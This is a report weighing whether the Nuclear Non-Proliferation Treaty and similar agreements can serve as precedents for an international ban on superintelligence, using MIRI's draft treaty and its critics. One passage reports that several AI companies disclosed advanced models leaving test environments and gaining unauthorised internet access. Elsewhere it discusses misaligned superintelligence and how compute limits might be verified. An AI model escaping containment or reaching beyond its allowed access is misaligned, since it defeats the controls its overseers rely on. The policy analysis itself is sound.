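# Are the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and Similar Treaties Precedents for Governing Advanced AI?

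## The treaties and the dispute about them

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is a 1968 agreement between states that already had nuclear weapons and states that promise never to acquire them. Nearly every country belongs to it. It is the best known of the global treaties on dangerous technologies. Others ban biological and chemical weapons or phase out chemicals that thin the ozone layer. People who want governments to agree on limits to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often cite these treaties as evidence that rivals can restrain a technology that threatens them all. Critics answer that the treaties came about under conditions that do not hold for AI, and so prove little about it.

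The critics' central claim is that states made these treaties after everyone had seen the danger, so the treaties do not prove that states can coordinate on AI, where agreement would have to come first. The forum post *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen* (2026) argues that nuclear arms treaties followed the demonstration of the bomb, whereas a pause in AI development would need to come before superintelligence exists. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and nobody has built it. A treaty is post-hoc if states agree to it after use, accident or measured harm has shown the danger, and pre-emptive if they agree to it before anyone has built, deployed or used what it forbids. The NPT is post-hoc, since it came 23 years after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

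The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects catastrophe from any superintelligence built with present methods, takes the other side. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft agreement on AI grants that the technology is unprecedented but maintains that the international community knows how to solve this kind of problem, and it likens the draft to the nuclear non-proliferation agreements. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a MIRI researcher presented a treaty with bans on large-scale training and said that such governance would not be unprecedented. The dispute continued at the end of September, when Gibbons (2026) argued in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are taking AI policy in the wrong direction.

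### What the NPT requires

The treaty opened for signature in London, Moscow and Washington on 1 July 1968. It entered into force on 5 March 1970, according to *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1970), a circular from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and forty other states had to ratify the treaty before it could enter into force.

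The NPT divides its members into two classes. Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries meet that test: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other country counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since. India, which exploded a device in 1974, could therefore join only by giving up its weapons.

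In Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to assist, encourage or induce a non-nuclear-weapon state to acquire them. In Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them, and not to seek help in making them.

Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude an agreement with the IAEA and accept safeguards, which are the accounting, inspections and monitoring the agency uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards cover all nuclear material in all of the state's peaceful nuclear activities. Article III also bars every party from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply to the material. It does not require the five nuclear-weapon states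 to open their own facilities to inspection.

In return, the non-nuclear-weapon states got two things. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and commits those that can to share equipment, materials and knowledge. Article VI commits every party to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament, but this duty to negotiate comes with no deadline and no ceiling on any state's arsenal.

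Article X allows a party to withdraw on three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must describe those events, but it alone judges whether they justify withdrawal. In Iran, members of parliament have drafted and registered bills for withdrawal, while the foreign ministry's spokesman said that the authorities had not decided to withdraw, according to *Иран готов выйти из ДНЯО, заявили в парламенте*, a Russian-language report by Вести Кавказа. Article X also set an initial term of 25 years, after which the parties would extend the treaty either indefinitely or for a further fixed period. In May 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

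The parties meet roughly every five years to review how the treaty is working. The eleventh review conference ended in May 2026 without agreement, as did those of 2015 and 2022. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the deadlock to a single regional issue, this time Iran. A failed review does not end the treaty, which remains in force with about 190 member states, as Deutschlandfunk's *Erneut keine inhaltliche Einigung nach Verhandlungen zum Atomwaffensperrvertrag* (2026) noted.

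### Who stayed outside, and what the IAEA does

Membership took a long time to reach that figure. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grant-making organisation Longview Philanthropy, recounts the history in an essay for Asterisk magazine. The United States and the Soviet Union, fearing a wave of new nuclear powers, entered what he calls a tacit partnership and began negotiating in earnest in Geneva in 1965. France and China, both already armed, at first declined to join the treaty. So did Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, some of which had active weapons programmes. Robichaud compares the early NPT to a white picket fence, more a signal than a barrier. Membership grew from 46 countries to 91 by 1975, and France and China joined as nuclear-weapon states in 1992.

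India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, later announced its withdrawal, and also has them. With the five recognised powers, that makes nine nuclear-armed states. They held 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90 per cent of them American or Russian, according to a Stockholm research institute's count cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

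The IAEA is separate from the NPT, though people often speak of them as one thing. The agency has its own statute, which dates from 1956, twelve years before the treaty. It helps states run nuclear technology safely and monitors those activities to see that they stay peaceful. The NPT brought many more states under the agency's monitoring by obliging every non-nuclear-weapon member to sign a safeguards agreement. Even so, the agency works by consent. Under a basic agreement, Robichaud explains, a country declares which materials and facilities it will submit to inspection, and the IAEA cannot impose conditions that the country has not accepted. After embarrassing discoveries in the 1990s, the agency drew up stricter rules, the Additional Protocol, which give inspectors more data and quicker access. Joining the protocol is voluntary, and it was in force with 140 states when Robichaud wrote.

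The IAEA verifies compliance, so that parties to a treaty can learn whether the others are keeping to it. Enforcement against violators is left to other states, and the NPT itself sets no penalty for a breach. The United Nations imposed sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea, and individual governments have also used pressure and force on their own.

### Training runs, chips and what an AI treaty might forbid

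Developers train a modern AI system by having computers process vast amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the system's internal numbers to improve its outputs. A frontier training run is one large enough to produce a model among the most capable in the world. Specialists measure a run's size in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations, and call the processing power that performs them compute. MIRI cites a 2025 estimate that about 30 models, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, had each taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) to train.

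Such runs need many chips. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so one chip running continuously would need more than 300 years to reach 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand chips would need under two weeks at that rate, and somewhat longer in practice because they spend time waiting for data from one another. To reduce these delays, developers group the chips in large data centres with fast connections. The supply of chips depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, and TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces.

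Private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the leading AI systems. MIRI assesses that the United States and China lead other countries by a substantial margin. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, calls China the only country besides the United States with genuine frontier capability.

MIRI's draft treaty would ban both superintelligence itself and training above a certain size. Its first article, modelled on Article I of the NPT, bars signatories from developing or deploying superintelligence and from letting anyone in their jurisdiction work towards it. Inspectors cannot tell from a half-finished training run how intelligent the result will be, so the draft also sets numerical limits. Runs above 10²² FLOP would require reporting and monitoring, and training above 10²⁴ would be illegal, as would more than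 10²³ FLOP of post-training (further training of a model that already exists). Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, roughly half a million dollars' worth of hardware in 2025, would have to move into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at full speed would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which helps explain why the drafters set the cluster threshold so low. The draft would also restrict research into more efficient methods, since each improvement lowers the amount of compute that a dangerous system needs.

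A ban on superintelligence would be fully pre-emptive. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would outlaw something that companies have been doing, and selling the results of, for years. Whether that ceiling would be pre-emptive or post-hoc depends on how much danger one thinks existing systems have already shown.

Other proposals differ in who would sign. MIRI would begin with a bilateral agreement between the United States and China and admit other countries later. PauseAI, a campaign group, wants a treaty that every UN member state signs, and an international AI safety agency similar to the IAEA. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) reports that 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union were the first to sign a September 2026 declaration asking the UN to consider a body that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI systems cross capability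 thresholds. The declaration does not call for a pause.

Neither Washington nor Beijing signed it. The two governments have agreed instead on a dialogue about "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Neither arrangement includes verification or enforcement, so War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes them as confidence-building measures, not arms control. No treaty of the kind MIRI or PauseAI has in mind exists, so the argument over precedents is about whether one could exist.

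### Three things a precedent can supply

People in this dispute often misunderstand each other because "precedent" can mean at least three things. A past treaty may show that something is possible at all (an existence proof), give later negotiators a design to copy (a template), or help estimate how often attempts of that kind succeed (a base rate). This report uses these categories to sort the arguments, but they are not standard in the literature.

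*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) is the closest published work to this. It reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz found that writers use the comparison as more than a template. They also borrow nuclear vocabulary, such as deterrence and stability, treat failures in nuclear history as warnings, and cite bold proposals from the 1940s so that bold proposals now will be considered. None of these uses requires AI to resemble nuclear weapons closely, so Hatz thinks that critics who only list the differences between the two miss part of the analogy's purpose.

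The three senses require different levels of proof. One clear case is enough for an existence proof, and each difference between that case and AI weakens it a little without refuting it. A template has to work in its new setting, so differences matter a lot. MIRI's draft uses templates throughout. It models its rules for consolidating chips on START I, the 1991 American-Soviet arms reduction treaty, and its short-notice inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention. In *Arms Control Trigger Mechanisms*, Schwab directly examines whether nuclear agreements can serve as a template, testing whether they share a distinctive design and whether that design could transfer to AI.

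A base rate is the most demanding of the three because it requires counting failures as well as successes. The count would include both the NPT and the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected that plan. Even a complete list would be short. Hatz repeats a warning from Zaidi and Dafoe, two of the scholars in the review, that nuclear history happened only once, which they call the n=1 problem.

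The NPT shows that hostile great powers can cooperate over their most dangerous technology, since Washington and Moscow wrote it together in the middle of the Cold War. But its design would be useless for preventing superintelligence. The countries that were ahead on a chosen date would keep what they had and could go on improving it, while the rest promised to abstain. American and Chinese companies, which are the most likely to build superintelligence, could therefore carry on. The design might suit a more modest aim. Hatz describes a proposal by Emery-Xu and colleagues, "NPT+", that would accept a limited number of actors having advanced AI and add norms for its use and a sharing of its benefits.

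Few people on either side would dispute these facts about the NPT. They disagree about how far it applies to AI, especially on four points. The first is timing, which includes whether states have ever bound themselves before a danger was obvious and whether AI's danger is already obvious enough. The second is detection, since a limit on training means little if a government can secretly exceed it. The third is enforcement. The two sides interpret the same record of violators differently, with some crediting the treaties for restraint and others thinking it would have happened anyway. The fourth is scope, because the NPT let the strongest powers keep their weapons, while a ban on superintelligence would have to bind those powers first.

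## The case against treating these treaties as precedents

The critics' objection about timing sounds like a single thought, but it has several parts, and critics usually leave one of them unsaid. Written out in full, it runs:

1. Governments accepted limits on nuclear weapons only after Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what the weapons do.
2. Limits on superintelligence would have to be in force before anyone builds it, because the first clear demonstration could itself be the catastrophe.
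3. Governments will not give up something valuable to avoid a danger that nobody has demonstrated.
4. Therefore the nuclear treaties do not show that governments can agree on AI in time.
5. Therefore governments probably will not agree on AI in time.

If the points about Hiroshima and the order of events are right, the nuclear treaties solved a different, and probably easier, problem. Predicting failure also requires the claim that governments will not give up something valuable until its danger has been demonstrated. The history of one weapon cannot establish a claim that general, and even one case in which governments gave something valuable up before such a demonstration would count heavily against it.

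### Why a warning might come too late

Hiroshima was a catastrophe for the people who lived there, but the rest of the world survived to draw conclusions from it. It also made the danger simple to explain, since one bomb had destroyed one city. The danger from superintelligence takes much longer to explain because it depends on predictions about a system nobody has built, and it is easy to mock as science fiction. Experts also disagree about it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, think superintelligence may be fairly close and could be disastrous. LeCun disputes both claims.

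Some supporters of a treaty hope for a warning shot, an event short of catastrophe that persuades governments the danger is real. Critics doubt that one will come in time. When a weak system misbehaves, it does little damage, and officials can blame bad engineering. A system powerful enough to remove all doubt may also be too powerful to stop. A useful warning would have to come from a system between these extremes, years before superintelligence. The NPT took about five years from serious negotiation to entry into force. AI capabilities already change faster than politics, so governments might not have that long.

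Ankit Panda and Christopher LaRoche, who study nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, doubt that the AI incidents of 2026 can produce the lasting political pressure that an oversight regime would need. In a September essay for Foreign Affairs, which Minval published in Russian, they note that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported advanced models leaving test environments and gaining unauthorised access to the internet. The reports alarmed Washington, but the incidents were remote from most people's lives and caused no large-scale harm. Panda and LaRoche still argue that governments should not wait for something worse before acting.

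Preparation could shorten the delay between a warning and a treaty. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) urges specialists to do the technical work on verification now, even if agreement looks politically unlikely. If inspection methods were already worked out, governments could make use of a fairly late warning, though it would still have to come before the catastrophe.

### Nine armed states would be too many

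Other critics begin by granting that the NPT worked. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons within a decade. Today nine states have them, and South Africa built them but later dismantled its arsenal. About a dozen others seriously pursued nuclear weapons and then stopped.

A superintelligence treaty only as effective as the NPT would be a disaster, at least on the assumptions of the people who most want a treaty. If a single superintelligence would kill everyone, as MIRI expects, a treaty succeeds only while nobody builds one. A critic can make this argument without believing that superintelligence is deadly, because the premise comes from the treaty's supporters.

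Nuclear non-proliferation can tolerate some failures because nuclear-armed states deter one another. When North Korea acquired the bomb, it gained good protection against invasion but little else, since other countries could still retaliate. Nobody has described an equivalent form of deterrence for a superintelligence that no government controls.

The argument does not apply to people who want an AI treaty to make accidents rarer or to slow the spread of dangerous systems, because they could accept a few failures. The NPT is also still an existence proof. But it looks much worse as a base rate because, under this argument, only treaties that stopped everybody count as successes.

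These critics usually point to other differences too. The five recognised nuclear powers gave up little under the NPT, and warheads have no commercial market like the one for AI. A state that cheats gains more when nobody is allowed the technology than when a few states are, as under the NPT, and a training run would be harder for inspectors to detect than a uranium plant. A limit on AI would also be harder to define. Engineers do not build a working bomb by accident, but AI developers improving an ordinary product might take a large step towards superintelligence without knowing it, and nobody can say in advance which step that would be.

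The line would also move, because improvements in chips and training methods reduce the hardware needed for a given result. If that continued long enough, a few engineers with consumer computers could build what only the largest companies can attempt today. Inspectors could not police every home computer, so a treaty that worked at first might become unenforceable even if no one had broken it.

One reply to this case accepts that an AI treaty would be harder to enforce than the nuclear treaties and that its limits would be somewhat arbitrary, but argues that it would not have to be permanent. It would only need to give researchers more time, which they would have to use quickly and well. Every great power also has a reason to want such a treaty to succeed, because its leaders do not want to die, and even a government tempted to cheat would prefer that the others comply. Governments have not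 tried especially hard to prevent nuclear proliferation, compared with other things they care about, so the NPT's results may understate what a serious effort could achieve.

If the aim is to buy time, a treaty should be judged by how many years pass before somebody builds a superintelligence. The NPT's record on a similar measure is not very comforting. India carried out its first nuclear test six years after the treaty opened for signature. If one new nuclear state had been enough to kill everyone, the treaty would have bought six years at most. India had never joined, so it did not cheat, but a treaty that began with only the United States and China would also fail to bind other countries until they signed or gave in to pressure. Six years might still be worth a great deal, depending on how much progress researchers could make in that time, which we cannot learn from nuclear history.

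### Plutonium, chips and degrees of power

Horowitz and Kahn (2025) make this case in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers. They are responding to people such as Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who have held up the IAEA as a guide for governing AI. They think the comparison with nuclear technology fails because AI has far more uses, nobody can stop others from getting its ingredients, and its military and political value rises by degrees.

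Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has a wider range of uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and weapons are the application that matters most between states. AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity. Armed forces are adopting it, but Horowitz and Kahn expect most uses to be commercial and many military uses to support decisions rather than serve as weapons. They accept that AI might help unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction, though they considered the risk uncertain when they wrote. They add that a larger supply of physics PhDs would also help weapons programmes, but governments do not regulate advanced degrees as they regulate weapons.

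Their second argument is about whether a resource is excludable, meaning that the people who hold it can stop others from getting it. Bombs and reactors need enriched uranium or plutonium, which few countries can supply. Horowitz and Kahn therefore describe the non-proliferation regime as in essence an export cartel. Its members share nuclear material with countries that want energy and refuse it to countries that want weapons. Such a cartel works only while its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere.

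Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to plutonium, and because so few firms can make them, many treaty supporters want to control compute. Horowitz and Kahn give several reasons to think this will not be enough. Smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China despite export controls. Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own, and expertise slightly behind the best is already spreading. Developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same hardware. And a trained model is software, so anyone who has one can copy it without limit, and companies profit from distributing it widely.

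Many developers release models that users can download and modify, and these tend to trail the most advanced systems. If they are still good enough for most business, most crime and the core military uses, controlling the most advanced systems might achieve little. Governments would have less reason to stockpile restricted chips, and a cartel that restricts those chips would lose its leverage.

The contrast with nuclear material is less sharp than Horowitz and Kahn make it. They call plutonium and enriched uranium minerals, but states have to manufacture both in reactors and enrichment plants, and the NPT restricts trade in the equipment as well as the material. Keeping others from obtaining nuclear material therefore depends largely on controlling a difficult industrial process, as it does with chips. The bigger difference is that inspectors can weigh and account for uranium after it is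 sold, whereas the same chips can run a hospital's records one week and train a forbidden model the next.

How long chips could serve as AI's equivalent of uranium depends on how fast the hardware requirement falls. If, for illustration, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability halved every year, a system that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train now would take 10²⁴, the ceiling in MIRI's draft, in a little under seven years. Controls on chips would work for those years and not many more, unless governments also restrained research into better methods, as the draft proposes. Horowitz and Kahn similarly think that export controls in general give the country imposing them a period before its competitors catch up, and that the policy question is what to do with it. The uses they mention are extending a technological lead and winning market share, which are not what advocates of a pause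 have in mind.

Third, Horowitz and Kahn argue that the value of AI depends on how good it is, whereas even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon changes how other states treat its owner. They cite the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as evidence of how much a country's first weapon matters. They group AI with aircraft carriers and combustion engines, where an old one is worth less than a new one and merely having one is not decisive. The NPT could sort its members with a yes-or-no test, but almost every country already has some AI, so the relevant question is how good it is.

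Arms control is also easier when the parties reach a level of capability beyond which more is hardly worth the expense, and AI may have no such level. A bomb that can destroy any enemy city is powerful enough for nearly every purpose, so nuclear states had little to lose by forgoing larger ones. A company or government with a very capable AI system would still gain from a more capable one.

Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might be the one exception, because it could give its creator a lasting advantage. Having it or not would then matter as much as having the bomb or not. They set this possibility aside because they consider superintelligence an ambiguous and unproven idea, but MIRI's draft is meant to prevent exactly this possibility. Their argument about value is therefore strong against an NPT for the AI of 2025 but weak against a ban on superintelligence, unless one shares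 their doubts about whether superintelligence can exist.

The case against the treaties includes both the argument that AI grows more powerful by degrees and the objection about timing, but the two are hard to reconcile. If AI's power grows gradually, its accidents will probably grow gradually too, and governments should be more likely to get a warning they can survive. A critic who expects no warning is assuming that the danger will arrive suddenly.

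Instead of the NPT, Horowitz and Kahn recommend models for managing technologies that many states and individuals already have, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Telecommunication Union, the US Food and Drug Administration and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. They would rather upgrade such bodies for AI than create new ones, and they think pursuing an "IAEA for AI" takes effort away from more practical work. These models suit AI if the task is to make a common technology safe and compatible across borders, but not if it is to prevent the creation of a system that nobody should build. Aviation standards, for example, govern how airlines fly but do not stop any country from having aircraft. Only the Food and Drug Administration can refuse a product outright, and its authority covers only the United States.

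### A flattering picture of the nuclear record

The critics discussed so far have mostly accepted the nuclear treaties' reputation and asked whether AI is different. Panda and LaRoche also question that reputation. They allow that nuclear history can offer inspiration, but deny that it supplies a ready-made template. One of the proposals they have in mind, by Google DeepMind researcher Haydn Belfield, would let only states with sufficiently developed domestic regulation possess powerful chips.

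In their account, as Minval translates it, pressure from the superpowers or the cost of a weapons programme often did more to restrain states than international institutions. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned early programmes after the United States offered them protection and trade and threatened to withdraw military support. Sweden and Switzerland decided that the bomb was too expensive. Argentina and Brazil changed course after becoming democracies. Israeli aircraft destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes. The non-proliferation regime could do little to stop governments that were determined to have the bomb and could withstand the pressure, as in India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea.

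Panda and LaRoche are just as wary of saying that arms control is why no one has used a nuclear weapon in 81 years. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American planners prepared to invade Cuba without knowing the full extent of Soviet nuclear forces there. A Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. When an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, the fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear weapons. The headline of Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian report on the essay, quotes the warning that luck can run out.

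If they are right, people who copy the treaty for AI would be copying a less effective part of the nuclear order than the willingness of two dominant powers to pressure other countries. An agreement on AI could still be possible, since the United States and China might be able to apply the same kind of pressure, but it would depend less on the text of a treaty than on whether those two governments wanted the same outcome.

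In February 2026, more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and think tanks met in Washington to discuss what AI policy could learn from the nuclear age. The Federation of American Scientists' account of the meeting, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), calls the nuclear analogy "informative and incomplete". Participants noted that everyone understands what a nuclear explosion does, while the risks of AI are uncertain and keep changing. They also contrasted the Manhattan Project, which the American government ran for less than $50 billion, with the more than $400 billion that companies are investing in AI data centres. Because companies are building AI, the government has fewer ways to direct it than it had with nuclear weapons.

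Private ownership also affects how widely the technology spreads. Gibbons compares the release of AI models with nuclear surety, the American term for the precautions that keep each weapon safe, secure and under authorised control. AI companies make money by doing roughly the opposite, getting their systems to as many people as possible. OpenAI's ChatGPT had a million users within days of its release in 2022 and 100 million within months (Klyman and Piliero, *AI and the A-bomb*, 2024). No nuclear state has distributed its weapons to the public, so there is no nuclear example of governments trying to recover control after such a release.

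### Weak precedents and doomed treaties

Showing that these treaties prove little does not show that an AI treaty cannot work, though critics often argue as if it did. It only removes evidence that such a treaty could work. The first treaty of any new kind has no close precedent, and governments have signed such treaties before.

Most of the specialists quoted here criticise the nuclear analogy without rejecting AI governance. Horowitz and Kahn write that the flaws in the analogy do not doom AI governance, although they expect attempts based on nuclear frameworks to fail. Gibbons wants binding oversight and regulation for every AI company, and suggests that if advanced models are as dangerous as some experts believe, they deserve the precautions applied to nuclear weapons. Participants at the February meeting convened by the Federation of American Scientists thought international engagement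 was necessary, even though a body modelled on the IAEA might not fit. In its own list of options, the federation favours building norms and confidence gradually.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania institute, judges traditional arms control ill-suited to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. It proposes replacing arms control with new arrangements, including an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is both harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks, a view that is compatible with a later treaty.

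Some opponents reject AI arms control outright. The title of Dodge and Hochberg's July 2026 paper for the National Institute for Public Policy calls it a disastrous mistake. Part of their case rests on distrust of Beijing. They interpret China's 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization as an attempt to set up a rival to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had created. This part of their case does not depend on any comparison between AI and nuclear weapons.

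The claim that the nuclear record is no guide to AI conflicts with another common claim, that the nine nuclear-armed states show how an AI treaty would turn out. If the record is no guide, its failures are as uninformative as its successes. A critic can reconcile the two claims by arguing that nuclear weapons were easier to control than AI, because the danger was plain, the materials were scarce and the commercial value was small, and that nine states have them even so. AI, being harder to control in all those ways, should therefore be expected to spread further.

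This version is consistent and gives the stronger conclusion some support, but it depends on AI being harder to control than nuclear weapons on balance. In one respect AI might be easier. Governments wanted the bomb because it protected them, and a bomb cannot decide to attack its owner. A government that believed superintelligence would destroy whoever built it would have much less reason to cheat. Few governments appear to believe that now, and one that expected to keep control of a superintelligence would have more reason to cheat than any nuclear proliferator ever had.

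## The case for using them, in whole or in part

Supporters of the precedents differ widely in how much they claim for them. MIRI holds that past agreements offer a model for almost every part of a ban on superintelligence. Others argue that governments could build up controls on AI piece by piece, as they did for nuclear weapons. Still others claim that non-proliferation alone has a record worth copying, or that a few clauses and ideas are worth borrowing. The more limited claims are easier to defend but give less reason to expect a treaty.

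### A treaty assembled from older treaties

MIRI has written two versions of its treaty. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The second, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), revised the text that November. Both contain the limits on training, chips and research described earlier, and both would let people keep using existing models. The halt could last decades. The conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest for ending it include a years-long record of success in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

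The two versions differ mainly in who would be in charge. The earlier one creates an International Superintelligence Agency in which every member state has a vote, with a 15-seat council that always includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The November version gives control to a council of the United States and China, which could admit other countries later. Either of those two countries could veto the technical staff's decisions. They would also check on each other directly, much as the United States and Russia did under START I.

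Scher and colleagues attach notes on precedent to the articles. The main parallels are these:

| Article | What it would do | Main precedents |
|---|---|---|
| I | Forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence | Article I of the NPT; the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons |
| IV | Cap the size of training runs | The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons; the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922; START I |
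| V | Move large groups of chips to declared sites within 120 days | Ship inventories under the Washington treaty; site data under START I; declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention |
| VI | Track new chips and deny them to non-members | Factory monitoring under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty; the NPT's trade rules; Cold War export controls |
| VII | Check continuously what the chips are doing | IAEA cameras and seals; sharing of missile-test data under START I |
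| VIII | Restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or undermines verification | The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946; the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering |
| IX | Interview researchers and follow their employment | A centre set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work; the IAEA's Additional Protocol |
| X | Allow inspections of suspect sites at short notice | The Chemical Weapons Convention |
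| XII | Permit force as a last resort | The right of self-defence in the UN Charter |

The parallels for Article IV are among the best because they counter the complaint that arms treaties barely constrain the strongest powers. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of their largest warships. START I required Washington and Moscow to retire more than four thousand warheads each. The draft would likewise cap training below what AI companies already do. But every signatory of those treaties kept a fleet or an arsenal, whereas a ban on superintelligence would let nobody have it.

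Some of the precedents also show that governments can make private companies comply with a treaty, which bears on the objection that companies do not sign treaties. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a law in 1998 to make American firms comply. It did much the same for the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that thin the ozone layer, by amending the Clean Air Act. Governments can also supervise private industry closely when they want to. Two federal inspectors work permanently at every commercial nuclear power plant in the United States, and American slaughterhouses may not operate without an inspector on site.

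Scher and colleagues also suggest that Taiwan could accept an AI treaty's principles and inspections without being a party to it, as it does with the NPT. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status complicates any treaty with Beijing. It says it considers itself bound by the NPT's principles, and it accepts IAEA inspections through a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

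Article VIII, the ban on research, has the weakest support. Its precedents are mostly American laws and wartime operations rather than treaties. Under the Atomic Energy Act, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it, and American courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. Laws like this are imposed by one government on its own scientists, so they do not show that two rival governments would trust each other to do the same.

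The Asilomar conference is not much better evidence. Scher and colleagues cite it because biologists there agreed not to do certain dangerous experiments. But Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, point out that the moratorium that preceded the conference was temporary from the start. It was meant to let the research go ahead under safety rules, and the scientists were the keenest to end it.

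The draft needs Article VIII because the computation required to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year, according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and the draft does not require anyone to report a run that small. The other articles also depend on one another. A cap on training, for example, cannot be enforced if nobody knows where the chips are. The table is therefore weaker evidence for the plan than it seems. Governments have done most of these things separately, for different technologies, but MIRI's plan needs them to do all of them at once for one technology. The drafters themselves write that precedent "demonstrates that the plan can be effectuated, not that it will be effective".

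They also accept the objection that the NPT let too many states acquire the bomb, and they would make the new treaty stricter. The NPT bars nuclear-weapon states from helping others get weapons. MIRI's Article I would commit every party to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to stop outsiders from building superintelligence. Under Article XII of MIRI's earlier draft, those measures could include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres, normally after sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. Members would agree in advance not to treat a measured strike as an act of aggression. A state could withdraw under a clause that echoes the NPT's, but it would have to give twelve months' notice, rather than the NPT's three, and surrender or disable its large chip clusters before leaving. The other members could still attack it afterwards if it tried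 to build superintelligence.

The NPT contains nothing like this, and a country that leaves keeps its reactors and expertise. So the NPT is no precedent for a superintelligence treaty on the points where that treaty would have to do better than the NPT.

### Would anyone cheat to get something fatal?

Aaron Scher claimed less in his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, which he gave three months before the November text. He wanted his audience to conclude only that the treaty's measures "have been done before to some extent", and he warned that this did not make the treaty normal or easy. He called a ban on AI research "only a little crazy" and admitted that verifying one looks hard.

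He also volunteered several of the differences that critics raise, including private ownership and the lack of a shared fear of AI, and compared the money at stake. He said the market for the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol banned was worth about $10 billion, while Nvidia's shares were worth $4 trillion. The first figure is the size of a market and the second is the value of a company, so they aren't directly comparable, but the AI industry is clearly far larger.

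One of the differences Scher lists favours a treaty: a misaligned superintelligence, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, would kill its makers too. Scher did not say what this implies for compliance, but it supports the earlier suggestion that a government would have much less reason to cheat if it believed this.

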